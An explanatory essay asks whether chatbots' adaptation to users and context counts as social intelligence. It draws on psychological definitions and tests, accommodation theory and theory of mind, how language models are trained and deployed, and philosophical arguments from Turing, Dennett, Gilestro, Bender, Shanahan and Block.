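# Does an AI system's adaptation to people and context amount to social intelligence?

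## What social intelligence and contextual adaptation mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage will continue. These chatbots show *contextual adaptation*, which means that they change what they say, or how they say it, in response to the user, the conversation so far or the social setting. *Social intelligence* is the ability to understand other people and act well in dealing with them. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether chatbots' adaptation amounts to social intelligence, partly because it has long been unclear what social intelligence is in people.

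Suppose that two people put the same question to a chatbot: what does stage II melanoma mean? One of them mentioned, a few messages earlier, that she has an oncology exam on Friday. The other wrote that his father received the diagnosis this morning. The replies might differ like this:

| | Reply to the student | Reply to the son |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Ulceration", "nodal involvement" | "Broken skin", "the lymph nodes" |
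| Tone | Brisk | Slower, with a first line about the news |
| Content | Thickness in millimetres, the subdivisions IIA to IIC | No sign of spread to the lymph nodes, what to ask the doctor |
| Choice of action | Offers practice questions | Holds back survival figures and asks whether he wants them |

Some of these differences are easier to produce than others. A user who writes "nodal involvement" is likely to get the same term back, and the system can repeat it without considering the user. Holding back the survival figures is a decision about what would help this particular man, and it could be wrong. He may be a nurse, or someone who is calmer with a number than without one. In that case, the system has misjudged him by treating him as fragile, even if its reply sounds kind.

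### Definitions

Psychologists defined social intelligence long before anyone wanted to apply the idea to machines. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, an article for general readers in *Harper's Monthly Magazine*, Thorndike (1920) argued that people have different amounts of different intelligences, and that examining three is enough for practical purposes. Mechanical intelligence is skill with things, such as a knife, a boat or a lathe. Abstract intelligence is skill with ideas and symbols. Social intelligence is "the ability to understand and manage men and women, boys and girls", or "to act wisely in human relations".

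Thorndike limited social intelligence to dealing with the actual people in front of someone. He classed general facts about people, such as those in books of history and sociology, under abstract intelligence. By that standard, a chatbot could hold a great deal of information about grief and still have shown only abstract intelligence. To show social intelligence, it would have to use that information in responding to a particular grieving person. The definition also doesn't require goodwill. Thorndike thought that a successful politician would commonly have done well as a salesman, a hotel clerk or a confidence man.

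The 1920 formula joins understanding to action, and most later definitions kept only one of the two. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, a review of how psychologists have tried to measure the trait, found only one other definition that included both, Philip Vernon's from 1933. Moss and Hunt in 1927 defined social intelligence as getting along with others, and Wedeck in 1947 defined it as judging people's feelings, moods and motives correctly. The popular science writer Daniel Goleman included both parts in a 2006 book and called them social awareness and social facility. ABC News' *Excerpt* (2006) from that book describes them as sensing what others feel and intend, and having the skills to act on it. In the melanoma example, noticing that the son may be frightened is awareness, and asking before giving figures is facility. Awareness doesn't guarantee facility, since many people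 can see that a friend is upset and still say the wrong thing.

A different tradition treats social intelligence as knowledge. "Intelligence" can mean the ability to learn and reason, or a body of information, as in "Central Intelligence Agency". The psychologists John Kihlstrom and Nancy Cantor point out in *Social Intelligence* (2000) that social intelligence has both meanings too. In 1987 they had adopted the less common meaning and redefined social intelligence as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. *Social Intelligence* (2019), a chapter in the *Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence*, explains that this fund includes knowledge of facts and of how to do things, and that people draw on it in their interactions, above all when pursuing important life tasks.

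A chatbot can more easily satisfy the part of this account about social knowledge, because human writing is full of it and a model trained on that writing has plainly picked up a lot in some form. But the definition is also about an individual with life tasks to pursue, and it is not obvious what a chatbot's life tasks would be.

### Why no test won general acceptance

Thorndike imagined testing social intelligence by showing a child photographs of faces and asking "Which lady would you ask to help you?", but he doubted that pictures could stand in for real people. For most uses of social intelligence, he wrote, "a genuine situation with real persons is essential". Social intelligence needs human beings to respond to, time to adapt, and face, voice and gesture as tools. A chatbot in a live text conversation has a person to respond to and time to adapt, but it can't use face, voice or gesture.

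The tests that followed mostly left this out. In the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, from the 1920s, people memorised names and faces, picked the mental state behind a remark and chose the best ending for a joke. Weis and Süß report that its scores correlated as highly as .70 with verbal intelligence (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) but did not agree convincingly with other measures of social intelligence. A good test should show the opposite pattern. J. P. Guilford's 1967 theory of intellect listed 120 abilities, 30 of them social. The tests built on it relied mainly on pictures, and in a typical item people chose the cartoon that best completed a strip. Guilford's group recognised that these tests measured understanding but not behaviour. In 1991, other researchers gave one of the batteries alongside a vocabulary test. The two sets of scores grouped together, and neither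 was closely related to how socially skilled people said they were.

Written tests of social intelligence did worst. In a 1978 experiment by Keating, they predicted how socially effective people's peers judged them to be no better than academic tests did. Weis and Süß suspect the format is the reason, because written language is sequential, unlike a real social scene, and a structured puzzle on paper requires much the same abilities as a school exam.

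Observing people's behavior gave better results, though not consistently. In 1983, Ford and Tisak rated people's conduct in an interview and found an ability distinct from academic intelligence. In 1984, Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward had participants play a doctor interviewing a patient. Their performance had few substantial correlations with academic tests, and some of those were negative. In 1990, Stricker and Rock had people respond to a subordinate in filmed scenes and found no coherent pattern.

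One sceptical explanation has long been that social intelligence is not a separate ability. David Wechsler, whose name is on a standard adult IQ test, held that it is just cognitive intelligence applied to social situations, and *Reframing Social and Emotional Development of the Gifted* describes this as the view that predominated. According to the review *Quantifying social performance*, researchers had largely abandoned the subject by 1940, took it up again in the 1980s, and have since relied mostly on questionnaires in which people rate themselves. However, *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* notes that self-ratings often do not correlate with observers' ratings.

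Written tests failed to separate social skill from verbal skill in people, so a high score on one is hard to interpret. The same problem arises when the test is given to a language model, whose greatest strength is verbal skill.

### How people adjust to each other

While the testers struggled, other researchers were recording what people do in conversation. The social psychologist Howard Giles founded communication accommodation theory, which is about how speakers adjust to one another. Giles, Mulac and colleagues, in *Speech Accommodation Theory*, trace it to work in 1973 on how accents converge in interviews. Giles (2016), in *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory*, describes a woman who for a time could not speak above a whisper and was surprised that other people whispered back.

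The whisperers were *converging*, or becoming more like the person they were talking to. Convergence in vocabulary, grammar or style is called *linguistic convergence*, and researchers can measure it by counting shared features. People also *diverge*. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe an experiment in which an English-sounding interviewer told learners of Welsh that theirs was a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners broadened their Welsh accents in reply, and one woman, after a silence, gently conjugated an obscene verb into the microphone. A speaker may also carry on as before, which the theory calls *maintenance*. When a researcher in Montreal asked English-speaking pedestrians for directions in French, nearly half answered in English.

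Matching is only one form of accommodation. Giles also counts simplifying one's language so the other person can follow, steering towards topics that concern them, marking who has what role, and offering comfort. The imagined reply to the son does several of these things but hardly matches his style.

According to the theory, speakers adjust because they want approval or want to assert who they are, and because they want to be understood. Attributing either kind of motive to a chatbot requires further argument. People also adjust to what they *believe* about the other person, which can be wrong. In one experiment that Giles recounts, low-status speakers talked faster and in a more standard accent, while their high-status partners slowed down and became less standard. Each thought they were matching the other, but their speech was diverging. The belief can also be a stereotype, as when carers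 oversimplify their speech to old people who don't need it.

At other times speakers seem to make no estimate, because much convergence is automatic and unconscious. So matching a partner's style is by itself weak evidence of insight in humans too.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want, know or feel, and so predict what they will do. The Transmitter's *‘Theory of mind’ in autism* describes the best-known test of it, which uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child is then asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child has to keep Sally's false belief separate from their own knowledge that the marble is in the box. Uta Frith and her colleagues found that most non-autistic children could do this by the age of four, while most of the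 autistic children they tested could not. In a harder version, children have to work out where Mary thinks Sally thinks the marble is.

Later work cast doubt on what the test measures. Language ability seemed to affect scores more than autism did, many autistic people passed but still had difficulty in everyday social life, and doing well on one theory-of-mind test did not predict doing well on another. A graduate student in the field told The Transmitter that a child's results in the laboratory and behaviour on the playground "don't necessarily match up", a worry Thorndike had already raised about laboratories.

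### How a chat model adapts

Chatbots arrive at their adjustments by a different route. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set out the basic machinery. A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The program selects a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. In a chat, the sequence normally contains the whole conversation so far. The son's remark about his father is therefore to the right of the bar for every word of the reply, and removing it changes the probabilities.

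The *attention* mechanism connects words that are far apart. At each layer of the network, it updates the numerical representation of every token with information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the model has to link "it" to "class". The same mechanism can link a question about melanoma to the word "father" several messages back.

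The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of websites, books and articles, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusts its internal weights to improve its predictions. In human writing, people tend to respond to news of a parent's cancer with sympathy and to a student's question with facts, and a model that predicts such text well has to reflect the difference. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions. Given only the question about melanoma, a base model might answer it, or it might write more questions for the same quiz.

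*Post-training* turns the base model into one that can hold a conversation. The developer trains it further on sample prompts with good responses, and then on human rankings of alternative responses, so that it is more likely to give replies people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The raters' preferences therefore shape how the model adapts to people. If they like replies that acknowledge bad news before explaining it, the model will produce more of them.

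Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, *The persona selection model*, says that the company deliberately trains Claude to respond warmly, but that human-like behaviour is the default and Anthropic would not know how to train an assistant without it. If the hypothesis is right, it complicates the question of who or what adapts to the son, because the candidate for social intelligence might be the network or the character it produces.

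Training usually stops before the conversation begins, so the weights stay the same while the student and the son type. Only the text in the sequence differs between them, and users do not write all of it. The company that runs a chatbot usually places *system instructions* ahead of the conversation, for example to be brief or to keep to medical topics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, contains a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds a promise that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, the company will not use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. The promise matters because hidden instructions can change what a user hears. Many products also have a *memory*, software that saves notes from earlier chats and inserts them into later ones. If the son comes back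 in a month and the chatbot asks about his father, it is probably because the software inserted a saved note into the new chat.

A *deployed assistant* is a post-trained model together with its instructions, its memory and often other tools. An experiment on a base model may reveal little about the assistant people use, and the same model can respond differently to the same person in two products.

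This account of how the system works does not settle whether it understands anyone. Millière and Buckner use the term *redescription fallacy* for the inference that a model pretrained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot have any sophisticated capacity. This inference leaves out post-training and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. They are just as wary of the opposite mistake, and treat good performance on a task as only provisional evidence of the underlying competence, because a model can be right for the wrong reasons.

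### Three readings, and two other questions

There are three competing interpretations of the reply to the son. On the *capability reading*, successful adaptation shows that the system has social intelligence, or is part of what social intelligence is. A system that reliably works out what the student and the son each need, and acts on it, has the ability the 1920 definition describes.

On the *pattern reading*, adaptation only reproduces patterns in human language, without any understanding of the people involved. The son gets a gentle answer because gentle answers follow such news in the model's training data.

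On the *participation view*, the skill may be real, but full social intelligence also requires commitments, stakes or shared standing with others. A chatbot loses nothing if it misjudges the son, and they have no relationship that the mistake could damage.

All of these concern intelligence, meaning what a system can do and how it does it. They leave open whether chatbots are conscious, meaning whether they have any experience, and whether they have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake. A newborn baby, for example, has moral status but almost no social intelligence. Most of the dispute over social intelligence can go ahead without a premise about consciousness. The exceptions are arguments that a system cannot understand a frightened man unless it has felt fear, or that nothing can be at stake for a thing that feels nothing.

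## The case that successful adaptation is social intelligence

The capability reading rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Social intelligence is an ability, and what someone can achieve in dealing with people settles whether they have it.
2. People attribute such abilities to each other, and to animals, on the evidence of flexible behaviour that fits the situation.
3. Some AI systems behave that way.
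4. Anyone who applies a stricter standard to AI systems needs a reason.

If the premises are true and nobody has a good enough reason for the stricter standard, those systems have social intelligence. The argument is a version of *functionalism*, the view that something counts as a mental state or ability because of what it does, regardless of what it is made of. The second of the four premises has the longest history.

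### Judging minds by behaviour

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In its first version, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions from another room. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator tell them apart. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

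The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. People avoid this problem with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing added that examiners already use conversation to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his imagined oral exam, a machine has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks why it didn't choose a winter's day, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. An examiner could question a chatbot about the son in the same way, by asking why it held back the survival figures.

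A short test can be passed by luck or tricks, so Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, extended the test to a lifetime. If you had written to a pen-pal all your life but never met them, you would still conclude that they had a mind. Harnad thought that if a machine could write letters indistinguishable from a person's for just as long, it would be "arbitrary" to deny it a mind merely because of what it is, since biology played no part in your judgement of the human pen-pal. He treated having a mind, thinking and being intelligent as the same thing. The argument is easier to accept for intelligence alone, and Turing likewise thought that the mysteries of consciousness could be left until later.

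*The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, objects to this picture of how people judge. It argues that they credit others with thought first because they look human, and only then because they respond coherently. The objection also applies to the pen-pal example, because anyone who opens a pen-pal's letter already assumes that a person wrote it, and a lifetime of letters only confirms that assumption.

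In *The Mimicry Trap* (2026), Gilestro replies with an example from animal research, his own field. Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for sugar. When the bees were later alone, they rolled the closest ball, although the demonstrator had moved one further away. A bee that was only copying would have chosen the further ball. Bees do not look human, yet this result counts as evidence of flexible intelligence. The second premise is therefore better as a rule for weighing evidence than as a description of what people do when they meet.

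### The intentional stance

The philosopher Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that having beliefs is a matter of how a system behaves, with nothing further hidden in the head to find. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can work from its physics, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. One can assume that it will work as designed, as people do in predicting when an alarm clock will ring. Or one can take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this last way really does have beliefs.

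Dennett considers the objection that a lectern would pass this test too easily. We can correctly predict that it will stay put by assuming that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He answers that nobody gains anything from the prediction, because everyone already knew the lectern would not move and whoever assigned it those beliefs chose them to fit.

But if the stance has to give an observer new information, whether a thing has beliefs seems to depend on how much the observer already knows. Dennett himself had written in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. Martians who could predict people particle by particle would not need to attribute beliefs to them, but it would be odd if people therefore had no beliefs.

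Dennett's later answer was that the Martians would be missing something real. In his example, Mrs Gardner learns by phone that someone is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss and stopping for wine. A human listener predicts that a car will pull up with two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict the same thing, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and it would not see that countless other sets of movements would have led to the same arrival. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it predicts behaviour successfully is an objective fact.

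We can apply the stance to the reply to the son by predicting the chatbot's messages on the assumption that it believes he is frightened and that it wants to help him. If the predictions stay accurate when he changes the subject, makes a joke or turns out to be a nurse, then by Dennett's standard the chatbot has beliefs about him. If they are accurate only when the word "father" appears, we could have predicted the messages just as well from that word alone, and attributing a belief to the chatbot adds no more than attributing one to the lectern.

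The standard also requires more of a system's internal states than it first appears to. A thermostat has a few belief-like states about a room, but if an engineer wired it to a water tank, the same states would be about water. A device with many ways of sensing and changing the room is harder to connect to something else, so its states are more definitely about that room. A chatbot is connected to the son only by a few typed lines, which a novelist trying out dialogue could equally have written. By this reasoning, whatever the chatbot believes is less definitely about him than what his sister believes, though that doesn't mean it has no beliefs about him.

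### Does the definition decide the matter in advance?

The first premise defines social intelligence by its results, and critics may object that this is exactly what they dispute. Gilestro defines intelligence as "the capacity to achieve goals across a wide range of environments", especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. If a chatbot does that with people, it is intelligent by definition, whether or not it understands them.

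Gilestro makes much the same criticism of the other side. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that language models lack intelligence because intelligence requires engaging with meanings, and the models work only on the form of text. Nothing a model did could count against this conclusion unless Floridi also said what evidence would show that a model engages with meanings.

Gilestro defends his definition as the one researchers use when they compare species or assess AI, not as the only legitimate definition or the correct theory of mind. Critics who want more than this must name the extra property, say what evidence would reveal it, and explain why it belongs to intelligence and not to something else, such as consciousness, embodiment or moral status. He separates functional intelligence from understanding, theory of mind and agency, so a sceptic can accept that a system has functional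 intelligence and still deny that it has the other three.

This is a fair demand, but it doesn't settle the question of *social* intelligence. Thorndike's definition had two halves, understanding people and acting wisely towards them. Results can show whether someone acts wisely. Whether they also show understanding depends on whether Dennett is right, and someone can reject his view without redefining intelligence. Gilestro later writes that granting a system all the functional markers while denying it "real" intelligence redefines the term in mid-argument, but that is true only of someone who accepted the functional definition to begin with.

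### Do any AI systems qualify?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022) that conversation pushes a system towards social understanding. He reasons that a listener forms a picture of the speaker and notices when something doesn't fit. To stay consistent, the speaker has to keep track of that picture, which means modelling the listener, including the listener's model of the speaker. This is theory of mind, so on his view a good conversationalist needs it from the start.

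His examples come from his 2021 conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. When he asked for its favourite island, LaMDA chose Crete, and when he suggested another, it stuck with Crete and gave reasons. He calls these answers bullshit, since LaMDA had never been anywhere, but says they were consistent.

The example is weaker than the argument needs. LaMDA's first answer was part of the text from which it produced the second, so it could have stayed consistent with the text without modelling the man reading it. Another exchange, a variant of the Sally and Anne test, is more relevant. Alice leaves her glasses in a drawer, and Bob hides them under a cushion while she is out. LaMDA answered correctly that she would look in the drawer, though it may only have recognised a well-known kind of puzzle. Agüera y Arcas argues that people should stop calling such a system's understanding fake until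 someone explains how to tell fake understanding from real.

Researchers have since tested stronger models than LaMDA, and more carefully. Gilestro cites Strachan and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 and 1,907 people the same set of theory-of-mind tests in 2024. GPT-4 did at least as well as the people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but worse at detecting a faux pas. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) introduces the term *interlocutor awareness* for a model's ability to identify and adapt to its conversation partner, and reports a systematic test of it. Results like these support the third premise, but written tests have often failed to separate social skill from verbal skill, even in people.

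The strength of the case also depends on the system. Gilestro makes his strongest claims about models embedded in products with tools, memory and feedback, weaker claims about chat models without these features, and very few about base models, which have no goals of their own. He says that even a chat model has only the goals that its training and instructions impose.

No current system has met Harnad's standard. He wanted letters that any judge would take for a person's over a lifetime, and he dismissed scores short of that as "numerology". He also noted that a machine with nothing but text could not tell you the colour of the flower you enclosed with its birthday letter. Today's chatbots can if you send a photograph, but they still can't keep up a lifetime of letters. In an interview with Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, Agüera y Arcas said that language models are truly intelligent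 but lack proper long-term memory. They can process a text as long as *The Lord of the Rings*, but they get worse as a conversation grows because they don't forget what no longer matters.

He also complained that critics take one silly mistake as proof that a model can't do something, whereas nobody concludes that people can't reason because one person got a brain-teaser wrong. That is a good reason to look at error rates instead of single failures, but it doesn't excuse a system that often fails with a particular kind of person.

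### Modest inflationism

The fourth premise puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a cautious version of this position in *Deflating Deflationism*. (Two of the four work in a Google team that Agüera y Arcas founded.) They use *inflationism* for the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are correct, and *deflationism* for its denial. They start by attributing a mind to whatever appears to have one until someone gives a reason to think the appearance is misleading, which they call a *defeater*. They examine two possible defeaters. One is that models fail when a task changes slightly, and the other is that training explains their behaviour without any mental states. They conclude that neither rules out mental states altogether.

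The remaining position is *modest inflationism*, which holds that people may by default attribute *undemanding* states such as knowledge, beliefs and desires to a chatbot, but should be much more careful about *demanding* ones, above all consciousness. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gives an undemanding account of belief. To believe that it is raining, a system needs an internal state that represents rain and plays the usual causal role of a belief, for instance by combining with a wish to stay dry to make the system take an umbrella. On this account, a chatbot believes that the son's father is ill if some state inside it represents that fact and guides what it writes, whether or not it feels concern.

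The default rests partly on what ordinary people say about chatbots, and they could all be mistaken. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, fooled some users within minutes. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this, and treat everyday usage as evidence about what the concepts of belief and desire cover. They think science can overrule that evidence, but that doing so has drawbacks.

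A more awkward objection is that the view may be trivial. Fodor's account could be wrong about human belief. If "the chatbot believes it" means only that the chatbot meets Fodor's conditions, then it does believe it in that sense, but we have learnt nothing about minds. The reply is that the conditions aren't arbitrary. Even if human belief involves more, they pick out a simpler mental state that really exists, which the paper calls *F-belief*, and any system that meets them has it.

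The reply works only if F-belief should count as mental, and a deflationist will want an argument for that. But some parts of social intelligence demand less than others. Undemanding states could be enough to keep track of what the son knows and has asked for, though not to share his distress. If dealing well with people depends mainly on this kind of tracking, modest inflationism largely supports the capability reading.

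A sceptic has one serious reason for a stricter standard. Developers train chatbots on human conversation, so we should expect them to sound human. Gilestro tests this reason with a thought experiment in which the same model arrives on an alien space probe, with no record of how it was made. He thinks many people would be more willing to call it intelligent. He doesn't accuse them of inconsistency, because a system's history is evidence about it. The dispute is about how much that history should count once there is plenty of evidence about what the system does and how it works inside.

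### The mimicry trap

According to Gilestro, some sceptics give the system's nature so much weight that no evidence could outweigh it. He calls this the *mimicry trap*. The sceptic starts out committed to the view that a certain kind of thing can't have some ability. The thing then does what would count as evidence of that ability in anyone else, but the sceptic reclassifies the evidence as imitation and so keeps the commitment. Each step can be reasonable on its own, and the combination is a trap only when no possible evidence could change the sceptic's mind.

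Gilestro offers seven tests for recognising it. Failing any *structural* test is enough for the diagnosis, but the *symptomatic* tests require a pattern of failures, since a single objection of that type may be sound. The remarks in the last column are invented examples.

| Test | Warning sign | As a remark about the reply to the son |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural** | | |
| Falsifiability | The critic can name no evidence that would change the verdict | "Whatever it wrote, it wouldn't understand him" |
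| Invisible absence | The supposedly missing quality is unobservable | "Every word is right, but there is no real insight" |
| Ontological precedence | The verdict follows from what the system is | "It's software, so it can't have understood" |
| **Symptomatic** | | |
| Consistency | The critic would not apply the standard to humans | "It misjudged one man, so it has no social sense" |
| Goal-post | The criteria change after a system meets them | "False-belief tests never really mattered" |
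| Mechanism | The objection concerns how it works, not what it does | "It only predicts the next word" |
| Contamination | Learning counts against the system | "It has read thousands of letters of condolence" |

Gilestro uses probability to explain what is wrong with an invisible absence. Let I mean that a system is functionally intelligent, B its behaviour and M the evidence about its mechanism. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives

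P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B, M | I) · P(I)

In words, the probability that the system is intelligent, given the evidence, is proportional to how likely that evidence would be if the system were intelligent, multiplied by how likely intelligence seemed beforehand. Suppose a sceptic adds a hidden essence, E, which a system must have to be "really" intelligent. If B and M are equally likely with or without E, no observation can change the probability of E. Gilestro concludes that E adds nothing and that Ockham's razor, the rule against assuming more things than necessary, removes it. A sceptic can answer this by saying where E would make a difference, for example in how a system treats a kind of person it has never met.

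He argues that people fell into this trap before computers existed. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and use one tool to fetch another, but doubters met each discovery with a new explanation, such as instinct, conditioned reflex or a narrow adaptation. His human example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772 the city's printers refused to publish her poems because they did not believe an African woman could have written them. Eighteen prominent men questioned her on the classics and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet". Others used her education against her, as if she had merely absorbed what she read.

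Gilestro stresses that he is comparing forms of argument, not wrongs, and that his case about language models does not depend on the comparison. The comparison would be weak support, because he chose cases in which the doubters were mistaken, while ELIZA's users made the opposite mistake of crediting a program with understanding it lacked. Wheatley was also human, with the same kind of brain as the men who examined her, so they had good reason to expect the ability they doubted. The examples show that a denial can be immune to evidence, but not that any particular denial about chatbots is.

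Gilestro accepts much scepticism as legitimate. A critic may hold that a model's words have no connection to perception and action, that it follows norms of language without recognising them as norms, or that training on human text produces a simulator of conversation rather than a participant. Gilestro regards these as open questions that evidence can bear on. He thinks it is fair to criticise particular systems for lacking their own goals and particular benchmarks for rewarding test-taking, provided nobody treats these criticisms as unanswerable. He also approves of *disciplined agnosticism*, which means staying undecided about a specific question while saying what would change one's mind. His one challenge to sceptics, the concession test, is to do the same.

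He calls two other objections legitimate but largely outside his subject. The first is that meaning requires a body. The second is that understanding language consists in taking part in social practices such as promising, correcting and being held to account. He may be entitled to set the second aside when discussing intelligence in general, but not when discussing social intelligence, since taking part in social life may be part of that ability.

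### Three strengths of claim

"The chatbot is socially intelligent" can mean three things of increasing strength. The weakest is that its behaviour *resembles* social intelligence. The reply to the son reads like one a tactful doctor might have written, and a single transcript is enough to establish this resemblance.

A stronger claim is that the system performs some of the functions of social intelligence, such as working out what a person already knows, noticing what worries them and choosing what to tell them, reliably enough that they are better off. To establish this, researchers need to test the system with many people in many situations, including some where the obvious response is wrong. The claim can be true of some functions but not others. For example, a system may be excellent at explaining a diagnosis but poor at noticing that someone wants to end the conversation.

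The strongest claim is that the system *has* social intelligence, a general ability to understand people and act well towards them. On a functional definition such as Gilestro's, this claim differs from the previous one in range, because the definition requires success across many environments. Gilestro counts conversation, fiction, planning and mathematics as different environments even when all are in text, but admits that a sceptic could call them one. People who reject the functional definition will require something more, such as a particular kind of inner understanding or a place in social life.

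Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* offers a scale for the range, from "toy" fragments of human ability, to everything a pen-pal can do, to everything a person can do with a body, to systems that also match people internally. Chatbots are somewhere between the fragments and the pen-pal. If the four premises hold, they support the claim about functions for whatever a system has reliably done, but they support the claim about the general ability only as far as the system's successes extend. Suppose a chatbot comforts the son well on Monday, and on Thursday he tells it that his father has died. If it asks on Friday how the treatment is going, with all of this in the conversation, it has performed one function of social intelligence and failed at another that a pen-pal would manage easily.

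## The case that adaptation only reproduces human language

The pattern reading explains the chatbot's success with the son on Monday and its failure on Friday in the same way. People who hear that someone's father is ill usually answer gently, and a few days later they usually ask how the treatment is going. A system that had picked up both habits from human writing without understanding anything about this man could easily comfort him on Monday and then, on Friday, ask how his dead father's treatment was going.

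### Form without meaning

The linguist Emily Bender is the best-known defender of this reading. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, separate the form of language, which is the marks or sounds themselves, from its meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair in which the expression can convey the intent. These intents are usually about something outside language, such as a mole on a father's back. A collection of text contains only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on form alone has no way to learn meaning.

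"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen either island taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting one islander's answers. It then cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

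A current chatbot can answer the question about the bear. Bender and Koller could reply that people have written plenty about bears, so the chatbot has simply learned from more text. But their premise that a system learns from form alone now fits fewer systems. Many models train on images as well as text, and post-training adds people's judgements of the replies. These give the model something besides text to learn from, though neither is the same as meeting people.

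In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues named this view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A *stochastic parrot* stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning". In a passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote, Bender and her colleagues deny that the resulting text is grounded in "any model of the reader's state of mind". If they are right, a chatbot has no theory of mind.

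They also explain why it seems to have one. People in conversation build a shared picture of the world and try to work out what the other person means. Readers do the same with generated text, so they supply the meaning themselves. Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that it is easy to think the computer has said something, "when in fact the computer just reproduced the patterns". The son may see concern in the chatbot's first line because he would see it in the same line from a friend. In a later post, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender objects to being credited with the slogan "AI is a stochastic parrot", since the phrase describes language models that people use to produce text.

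The explanation shows how readers could be fooled, but it can't establish that they are, because readers interpret letters from friends in the same way, and those friends do mean something by what they write.

### Agency without intelligence, and role-play

Floridi, the philosopher whom Gilestro criticises, accepts that AI systems act successfully but denies that they need intelligence to do so. In a 2023 paper on ChatGPT, he called AI "agency without intelligence". On this view, a chatbot can help the son without knowing what a father is, just as a dishwasher can clean plates without knowing what a plate is. No amount of evidence that chatbots help people would therefore contradict Floridi's view, which puts him at risk of falling into the mimicry trap.

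Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, proposed a different account in 2023 with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in which a chatbot plays a role set by its training and the conversation. We can then say that the character is worried about the son without saying that the network is, just as we can say that Hamlet is worried about his mother without saying that the actor is.

They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and answers questions about it, but a language model need not pick anything. If you rerun its final turn, it may reveal a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. Perhaps it also has no settled view of the son, so that one run might treat him as fragile and another might give him the survival figures straight away. Models that write out private reasoning before they answer can avoid the problem in the game by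 choosing an object in that reasoning and sticking to it.

Role-play is a weaker objection to the capability reading than it seems, because some roles can't be played well without the skill they portray. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, but nobody can play a chess master through a real game without playing good chess. If dealing well with the son is mostly a matter of choosing the right things to tell him, a system that plays a tactful adviser well enough has the skill. If it requires caring about him, a system could play the adviser convincingly and still lack the skill.

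### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test but obviously not be intelligent. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that fits into the time allowed. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with the exchange so far and prints the next line. This machine could talk to the son about melanoma as well as any doctor, but it would work out nothing about him, and any tact in its replies would come from the programmers. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not only on the behaviour itself. This directly challenges the capability reading's first premise, that results determine who has social intelligence.

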